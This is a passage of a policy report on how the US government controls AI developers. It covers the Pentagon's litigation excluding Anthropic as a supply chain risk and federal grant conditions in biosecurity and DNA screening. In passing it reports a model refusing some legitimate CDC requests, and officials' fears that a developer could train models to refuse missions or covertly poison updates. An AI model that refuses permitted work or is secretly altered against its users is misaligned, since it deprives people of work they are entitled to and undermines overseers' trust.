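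The reliability argument doesn't strictly require a developer's veto, because the department could set suitable limits itself if it tested models thoroughly and accepted the results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, found reasons to doubt that it does this consistently. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's October report on a survey of officials responsible for 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions by February.

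Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which are non-binding guidance. Still, the survey weakens the government's claim that a developer can safely leave these judgements to the department. The government has the stronger case about who should control a system that troops already depend on, but developers do on whether a model is fit for a task in the first place.

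### A flaw in a deployed model

Suppose a developer supplies a model that summarises 4,000 field reports a day for a military operations centre. While testing a newer version, its engineers find that one kind of table makes the deployed model swap the positions of friendly and hostile units. The flaw affects one report in 200, or 20 a day. With a private customer, the developer might patch the model within hours or switch it off.

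The developer's first step is to warn the department and show it how to reproduce the error. Nothing in the public text of NSPM-11 prevents this. Patching the model is harder, because a change to how it reads positions is almost certainly a material modification and so needs approval before the developer installs it. The department will want to test the patch, since a hurried fix can break something else. If the tests take ten days, the model will garble about 200 more reports, which will go uncorrected unless people catch the errors.

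The developer might prefer to withdraw the model until the patch is ready. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* interprets the memorandum as preventing the developer from doing so on its own, even over safety concerns about how the military is using the model. The department may have a good reason to refuse a withdrawal. If the centre's staff can read only 1,000 reports a day without the model, 3,000 would go unread every day, and one of them might warn of an attack. It would be better to keep the model running and have a person read every report that contains a table.

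The case is harder if the department does nothing. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to include remediation and recovery, but no other part of the public text uses the term. The text sets no deadline for deciding on a patch and doesn't assign responsibility for any harm in the meantime. If the developer shut the model down anyway, it would probably breach any contract clause written to carry out the memorandum. One shutdown is hardly a repeated pattern of conduct, but the agency could still end the contract.

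The two sides could settle most of this in the contract. They could let the developer install an agreed class of emergency fixes at once and report them afterwards, and give a named officer 24 hours to decide on anything larger. An officer who kept using the model against the developer's warning would have to record the reasons. These terms seem compatible with NSPM-11 because the developer would still have no veto. Some of the unpublished agreements may already contain them.

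## What happens when a developer refuses the government's terms?

After Anthropic refused the Department of Defense's all-lawful-use term in February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth excluded Anthropic as a supply chain risk under two statutes. A federal judge in California set aside one of the exclusions in August. An appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other in September, and it appears to have remained in force in early December.

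### The two restrictions

Judge Rita Lin set out the history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with a looser usage policy than the commercial product. The policy allowed officials to analyse foreign intelligence or support offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department worked with those limits for about two years, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

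In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them and kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

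Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

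Officials had other complaints. Michael said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic put media reports in the record that identified the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro. Before the department took any action, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to that use. Still, a commander who heard about the executive's question might reasonably have wondered whether the company would object next time.

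### What officials announced and what the orders did

Trump posted his directive at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, apparently before Hegseth's deadline passed. He told every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, gave some of them six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

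Read literally, Hegseth's post would have stopped an airline that flies troops from using Claude to answer passengers' emails. The government later conceded in court that no statute gave him the power to order this. But he didn't withdraw the statement, and several law firms suggested that defence contractors might do best to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

The formal orders came the following week and were narrower.

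| Act | What it said | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | All agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology | A permanent injunction blocks agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Military contractors may do no business with Anthropic | Lin found it unlawful and set it aside |
| Section 3252 determination, 3 March | Excludes Anthropic from purchases for national security systems | Lin set it aside |
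| Section 4713 determination, 3 March | Excludes Claude from the department's supply chain | In force after the D.C. Circuit upheld it |
| Chief Information Officer's memorandum, 5 March | Components must remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and contractors may not use them in defence work | Appears enforceable under Section 4713 |

Under the 5 March memorandum, a contractor can still use Claude for its commercial customers, but not to write software for the army. The 180-day period ran until 1 September.

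Civilian agencies acted on Trump's post without waiting for a formal order. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff received an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). Section 3252 gave no basis for any of this, because it doesn't authorise the Defense Secretary to exclude a company from other agencies' work.

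Designation was also harsher than the usual ways of dropping a vendor. The department could have ended its agreement with Anthropic and bought other models, leaving the company free to work for other agencies and for defence contractors. Even debarment normally ends within three years and comes with procedural protections. Hegseth's letter under Section 3252 took effect immediately, had no end date, and gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal.

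### Two definitions of supply chain risk

In 2010, Congress passed what became Section 3252 because it worried that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It passed Section 4713 eight years later as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The two sections' definitions share much of their wording, and the court rulings depended largely on the words that differ. The text of Section 4713 here comes from quotations in the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

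| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What it interferes with | The design, integrity, production, operation and so on of a national security system | The design, integrity, operation and so on of covered information technology |
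| The effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | A similar list of verbs that includes "manipulate" |

An American company can count as "any person" even if no one shows that it is hostile. "Subvert" suggests working against a system's owner, but "manipulate" can also mean handling or adjusting something, as when a doctor manipulates a joint. "Degrade" implies making the system worse, while someone can manipulate a function just by changing it.

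Both definitions begin with sabotage and malicious functions, so a reader could take "otherwise manipulate" more narrowly, to mean other acts of that kind. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one verb, and it had the older text available when it chose different words in 2018.

Under either statute, the Secretary must find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires him to tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered and why they would not work.

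### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March, and on 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked the two posts and the Section 3252 designation. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" that the statute let officials brand an American company a potential adversary. The injunction didn't require the department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

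On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, deciding them without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. Her most serious finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To establish this, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could then win only by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

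Much of the evidence on motive came from the officials' own statements. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation, which was dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. In it, he said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

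The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin rejected this because the department had worked under the same restrictions for two years, and nobody in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government said the continuing talks showed that speech was not the problem. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic publicly while still trying to make a deal with it in private.

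Her finding is most convincing for the two posts, because they have little to do with technical risk. The formal designation is a closer case, because Michael also relied on the refused contract term and the questions about the military operation in his memorandum.

Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, which she read as covering covert acts and hacking. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. It also presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and that the department and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and by the summer the government said its concern was that the company might secretly "poison" a future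 version.

The department also failed to follow proper procedure. It did not discuss less intrusive measures in its letters to Congress. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided it instead. Lin found that Anthropic had a constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, because officials had not shown that there was an emergency.

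Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's directive and issued a permanent injunction against the agencies that had taken part. Those agencies may still stop using Claude for lawful reasons. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, so a future order to stop using a particular vendor might be upheld if the President had a better reason and the vendor got a hearing.

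Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, thought Lin had given too little weight to the department's uncertainty about a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. "A company may criticize the government and decline its business," he wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), but he argued that the department must be able to make demands of a provider on which missions depend. Lin might have agreed with much of that, because she accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but they disagree about what it may do to the supplier it rejects.

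### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic challenged the Section 4713 determination in the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Anthropic said it still wanted to work productively with the government.

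At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth. They suggested that AI's unpredictability and the department's loss of trust in the vendor might be reason enough for the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Katsas wrote the 2-1 decision of 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

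Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He wrote that the department faced a "certainty" of manipulation, not just a risk. RedState also quotes him as saying he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". He considered them irrelevant because Section 4713, as he read it, concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why. He found no conflict between this reading and Lin's reading of Section 3252, where the word "adversary" implies hostility.

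The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude presented a national security risk. It relied on Claude's refusals of requests from government users and on the argument over the overseas operation. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could change Claude Gov after delivery. The court still found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

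This seems to conflict with Lin's finding that the usage policy for defence work was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Both can be partly right, because Anthropic couldn't stop the department from misusing a model it had already delivered but could train the next one to refuse. The government's best-documented example of a refusal is weak evidence of that danger, because it involved the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In that case, Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The department could also have declined to install any new version that failed its tests.

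On the speech claim, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its views on AI policy. The two courts reviewed different actions, and Lin had two angry posts to consider as well as a formal designation. But she had rejected much the same explanation for a designation Hegseth made the same day, so the rulings are harder to reconcile on motive than on the wording of the statutes.

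They also differ on due process. Katsas found it enough that the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons, and let the company contest them. Lin had required advance notice, relying partly on an August decision in which the D.C. Circuit itself found that the government owed Hesai notice before labelling it a Chinese military company. Hegseth's finding that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action under Section 4713 may partly explain the different result.

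Henderson argued that the majority had read the statute far too broadly. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product poses no such threat. She wrote that a contractor would now have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

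### Would any developer that trains refusals qualify?

All frontier AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on Katsas's reading of "manipulate" they probably all meet that part of the definition. A developer that trains a model not to explain how to make nerve agents has deliberately changed what the model does. The department may welcome that refusal, but the developer's good motives don't exempt it from the definition. The same reading could apply to a drone maker whose software prevents its drones from flying near airports.

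Even when the definition is met, the Secretary can exclude a developer only after finding that removal is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. These requirements should protect most developers most of the time. For example, if a model won't discuss nerve agents with a military laboratory that works on antidotes, the developer can supply a version that will, and the department would then struggle to explain why it needed to ban the company.

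The protection depends heavily on how closely judges examine the Secretary's findings. Lin looked for evidence that the department had considered alternatives and found only boilerplate. The D.C. Circuit, reviewing a determination under a different statute, accepted Hegseth's conclusion that no lesser measure was reasonably available. If later courts are as deferential as the D.C. Circuit, the limits in Section 4713 will restrain a cautious Secretary much more than a determined one.

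The government has several arguments that the ruling is narrower than it looks. One is that Anthropic was excluded because it refused an essential contract term, so a developer that accepts the term has little to fear from training ordinary refusals. But the government weakened this argument in California by telling Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model to reflect its own moral judgements, whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties by signing on 27 February. Accepting the government's terms may therefore not protect a developer that officials distrust this much.

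Another argument is that a company can decline defence work, but the department excluded Anthropic even after it had offered to leave and help with the transition. The government's practical answer is that if the department merely stops buying from Anthropic, Claude can still reach it inside other companies' products. Lin replied that Michael never mentioned that concern in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

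A later court could limit the decision to its facts. Anthropic claimed a right to forbid some lawful missions, it could train that restriction into future models, and it had already had a dispute with the department over an operation. Few developers fit all three descriptions. But even that narrow reading would let the department exclude the next developer that took Anthropic's position, which is the case that matters most for the department's bargaining power. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could use the statute against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims.

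The ruling may also encourage developers to move limits out of a model's training and into contracts. Katsas based his reading on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. A developer that put the same limits in its contract and trained its model to obey every lawful order would be harder to accuse of manipulation, but it would give up the only form of those limits that works without the customer's cooperation.

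### The request for rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also objected that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Anthropic warned that US companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026).

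Two days later, Kevin Frazier took up the statutory argument in Lawfare with *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026). He objected that the court had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words indicated that it had different threats in mind. That criticism is fair if "manipulate" is ambiguous, but weaker if the switch from "adversary" and "subvert" to "any person" and "manipulate" was deliberate.

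Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported the petition, as did other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). A Trump-aligned think tank opposed it and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026).

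*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government filed its opposition on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions for the full court to settle. That argument fits the view that the decision concerns one vendor's unusual record, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition that covers "any person".

The full court appears not to have ruled on the petition by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

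### What the exclusion cost

Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department. It expected its 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Its defence agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, so a loss of even $2 billion would be 20 times that annual value. Most of the threatened damage would therefore have come from the effect on other customers.

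Nobody rebutted these figures, but they are a forecast by a party to the lawsuit. When Lin issued her injunction, the formal orders had been in effect for only about three weeks and the two posts for 27 days. In that time, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with what it described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Investors raised similar concerns. Defence contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it.

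The clearest case of a rival replacing Claude came from outside defence. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, though the record doesn't show how much of that contract Anthropic lost. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the defence department within hours of the break, and the classified-network agreements with eight companies followed in May. The department therefore had alternatives, but the agreements don't show how well they replaced Claude.

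Technology trade associations told the court about "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Their members would have to re-engineer some products to keep their defence contracts. The associations supported Anthropic, so they had a reason to stress the damage, but their account fits the instructions that agencies sent to staff.

The government noted that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. Yet that injunction did not suspend the Section 4713 exclusion, which the D.C. Circuit had left in place. Anthropic evidently kept growing while excluded from defence work, though it might have grown faster otherwise. This suggests that the threat to its civilian and commercial business endangered the company much more than losing the department as a customer did.

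The risk to contractors rose again after the September decision. The National Law Review advised them to treat the exclusion as an active requirement and to look for indirect uses of Anthropic's technology, such as a supplier's software that calls Claude in the background. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, complained about the uncertainty.

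Meanwhile, parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. On 7 April the company announced that it would make Mythos, its new model, available for defensive cybersecurity work, and it gave government partners access. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April for talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". According to news reports in the court record, OMB began preparing a way for agencies to use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency began deploying it.

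The National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, was reportedly adopting a new Anthropic model, Mythos, while the department defended its exclusion of the company in court. Officials may have had a special arrangement for Mythos. Even so, the reports suggest that a developer with a sufficiently useful model keeps some bargaining power after the government formally excludes it.

### Whether the case deters other developers

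Lin inferred that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably as a warning to other AI companies and defence contractors. The behaviour of Anthropic's competitors doesn't show whether the warning worked. xAI had reportedly accepted the all-lawful-use standard before the designation, and OpenAI reached its agreement at almost the same time as the designation. Google reportedly agreed in April, when the threat was obvious, but it may have wanted the business anyway. Hegseth had said the other vendors never raised Anthropic's concerns, and if that was true, they did not need to be deterred.

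Deterrence is also hard to observe when it works, because a developer that fears exclusion may never ask for a restriction. Better evidence would be internal documents showing that a company had planned to insist on a limit but dropped it after February, and why. The court filings come closest to this. The trade associations said their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate. But these briefs were written to persuade a judge, and the people who signed them were still willing to speak out.

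Anthropic kept both restrictions through the ultimatum and the exclusion, and was still fighting in court in the autumn. A severe penalty can therefore fail to change a developer's terms, at least when the developer has large revenues elsewhere, can pay for two lawsuits and wins an injunction within a month. A smaller company that depended on defence contractors might have signed on 27 February, and outsiders would probably never have learned that it had objected.

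## What can research grants and other federal support reach?

Anthropic could hold out against the Department of Defense partly because it had large revenues elsewhere. Research grants give the government even less influence over frontier AI developers, which fund their own research from sales and investment and could give up every federal grant with little change to their budgets. In the mid-2020s, federal agencies spent roughly $3 billion a year on unclassified AI research. OpenAI alone spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, according to The Information.

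Grants matter much more to universities, small firms, and the academic and nonprofit groups that evaluate other people's models than to frontier developers. An agency could require a university to test any model it trains with grant money before releasing the weights, or require evaluators to publish their methods. It could not use a grant to get an evaluator access to a developer's unreleased model, because the developer isn't a party to the grant and can refuse.

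Funded researchers are also customers, so a condition on what they buy can affect suppliers that take no federal money. Biological research has the longest record of both approaches.

### One rule for a whole institution

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, has had guidelines on recombinant DNA since 1976. They cover experiments that join genetic material from different sources or use synthetic versions of it. If an institution receives any NIH support for such research, the guidelines apply to all such research there, including projects that a company or charity pays for. A biosafety committee at each institution reviews the experiments, and some of the riskiest also need NIH's approval. If a privately funded team breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end the grants it gives that institution for recombinant DNA research.

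This is an entity-wide condition, though it covers only one field of research. A university with hundreds of NIH grants has a strong reason to supervise every laboratory. A biotechnology company with no NIH support can follow the guidelines voluntarily and register its committee with the agency, but NIH has no grant to withdraw if the company stops following them.

A similar rule would cover less of the risk in AI. Universities do much of the riskiest biological research, whereas the most capable AI models come from companies that don't need grants. Such a rule could still matter for specialised models, such as those that design proteins or viral genomes, because academic groups can afford to train them.

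### Executive Order 14292

President Trump took a harsher approach to gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. In Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), he told agencies on 5 May 2025 to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. An earlier policy had been due to take effect the next day, and institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH then gave funded institutions only 12 days, from 18 to 30 June, to review their projects and report any dangerous gain-of-function research (Elliott, 2025).

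The order's penalties resemble those in the DEI certification. Every life-science grant and contract must make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which can lose its current funding and be barred from life-science grants for up to five years. A medical school that depends on NIH funding probably could not survive those penalties in its present form.

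Trump also recognised that these penalties would not affect research done without federal money. He gave officials 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous research that was not federally funded, and to draft legislation for any powers they lacked. Advarra predicted in *The Executive Order that Brings Private Bioresearch Under Federal Oversight* (2025) that private companies might have to submit such work to biosafety committees. Advarra sells such reviews, so it had a commercial interest in the prediction.

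The rules still do not cover the companies. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, came more than ten months after its deadline. It left privately funded research to an interagency working group and acknowledged in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function work would take "additional statutory action".

The federal policy on gain-of-function research prohibits federal funding for experiments with a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if the results could seriously harm society. An independent federal panel must first review any experiment that only might produce such an outcome. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, earlier policies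 relied mainly on lists of pathogens, while this one can apply to any biological agent.

Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals qualify, and the panel can audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If funded work unexpectedly comes to qualify, the researcher must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours.

Suppose a foundation pays a university laboratory to make a flu strain spread more easily. If the university receives federal life-science money, it must look for such projects and report this one every year to its main funding agency. The policy only "strongly" encourages the university to stop the experiment, but the certification in Trump's order may put its grants at risk if it continues. A company doing the same work without federal money has no duty to report it. Officials warn that a company without equivalent oversight may lose eligibility for future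 grants and contracts, though this matters only to companies that expect to want them.

The policy also leaves out most AI work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. For example, a university can use a federal grant to train a model that designs viruses without triggering the ban. The rules apply once someone proposes to make a designed agent in a laboratory. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI's role in biology.

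Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue guidance on carrying out the policy. The 2025 suspension continues until they issue that guidance and set up the review process.

### Reaching DNA suppliers through their customers

Laboratories often order DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence they want. The supplier can screen the order for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, but no federal law requires it to. In 2023, the Biden administration decided to make screening standards a condition of life-science funding. Officials said this would create "powerful incentives" (quoted in Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI being used to create*).

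Under the resulting 2024 framework, researchers could spend federal life-science money only with suppliers that followed the standards, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. The government could therefore affect a supplier's sales without having a contract with it. But the framework relied on suppliers to report their own compliance. *Customers* (2025), the centre's guide for buyers, explains that a customer could comply by finding a statement of adherence on the supplier's website.

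The first requirements took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months, during which suppliers faced considerable uncertainty. A stricter standard, based on a sequence's function as well as its resemblance to listed pathogens, was due on 13 October 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the promised guidance had not appeared eleven days before that date.

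The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the companies that screen orders, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers must submit orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, to a verified screener. They must also check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

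The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. These machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Funded institutions that break the rules risk False Claims Act liability and up to five years without federal money.

Private laboratories can still buy from any supplier, including those that don't screen orders. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that a supplier with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but nothing requires it to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Gammack, who works in the industry, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that "providers that skip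 screening may win the order."

Biosecurity researchers welcomed the change but found other gaps, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, which summarises a report in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that someone could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules cover only new benchtop machines and don't require suppliers to replace older ones. She also objected that the policy applies only in the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more optimistic about its effect abroad, because foreign suppliers may adopt US standards to keep access to American customers. This incentive should work for foreign suppliers that sell to US universities, but it gives others no reason to change.

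| Rule | Federally funded work | Other work at a funded institution | Organisation with no federal research money |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | Must comply | Must comply if NIH supports any recombinant DNA work there | Voluntary |
| July 2026 gain-of-function policy | Ban on dangerous experiments; review of possible ones | Must check for such work and report it yearly | Encouraged to adopt similar oversight |
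| November 2026 DNA screening policy | Must buy from approved suppliers | Appears to face the same buying rule | No duty |

Congress could require gene-synthesis providers to screen every order. Senator Tom Cotton's bill of January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to impose this requirement, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A House bill has similar aims, and both appeared to be pending in early December. The heads of major AI companies support mandatory screening, according to GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. Besides protecting the public, screening would help their companies, because if suppliers stop dangerous orders, less depends on whether a chatbot refuses to help design them.

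An agency could write a similar buying rule for AI that lets grantees use only models from developers that pass certain safety tests. But the DNA rule is effective because research laboratories are the DNA suppliers' core customers. Laboratories probably account for a small share of sales at a frontier AI developer that sells to businesses and consumers around the world. If the tests were expensive, the developer might prefer to lose the laboratories' business.

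Congress can put the same restriction on grants, contracts and loans in one law. The BIOSECURE Act of December 2025 restricts the use of all three for equipment and services from certain biotechnology companies, according to K&L Gates' *BIOSECURE Act* (2026). A comparable AI law would affect more of a developer's customers than a rule that applied only to grantees.

### Federal land, laboratories and computing

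Frontier developers want some things from the government, especially sites and electricity for data centres. In Executive Order 14141 of January 2025, President Biden planned to lease Defense and Energy Department land to companies that would build "frontier AI infrastructure" (*Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, 2025). He promised that the projects would not raise costs for families and would set aside some computing capacity for small firms.

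In return, the companies would pay to build and run the data centres, match their electricity use with new clean power and buy some American-made chips. They would also follow federal guidelines on physical, cyber and supply-chain security, and work with the government's AI Safety Institute to evaluate models at the sites for national security risks. The order's security and evaluation terms are the clearest federal attempt to trade a benefit developers wanted for safety work on their most capable models.

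The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records that Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 through Executive Order 14318. No developer had yet built a data centre under it. Trump kept the plan to offer federal land and added faster permits and possible financial support, including loans, grants and tax incentives, but dropped the clean-power requirement and the terms on evaluating models. On 24 July, the Energy Department named sites in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee.

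An agency can still negotiate security terms in a lease, since a landlord has a legitimate interest in how its tenant protects a valuable site. Permits are less promising, because an official reviewing a project's effects on a wetland would have trouble justifying a demand that the company test whether its models can help with cyberattacks.

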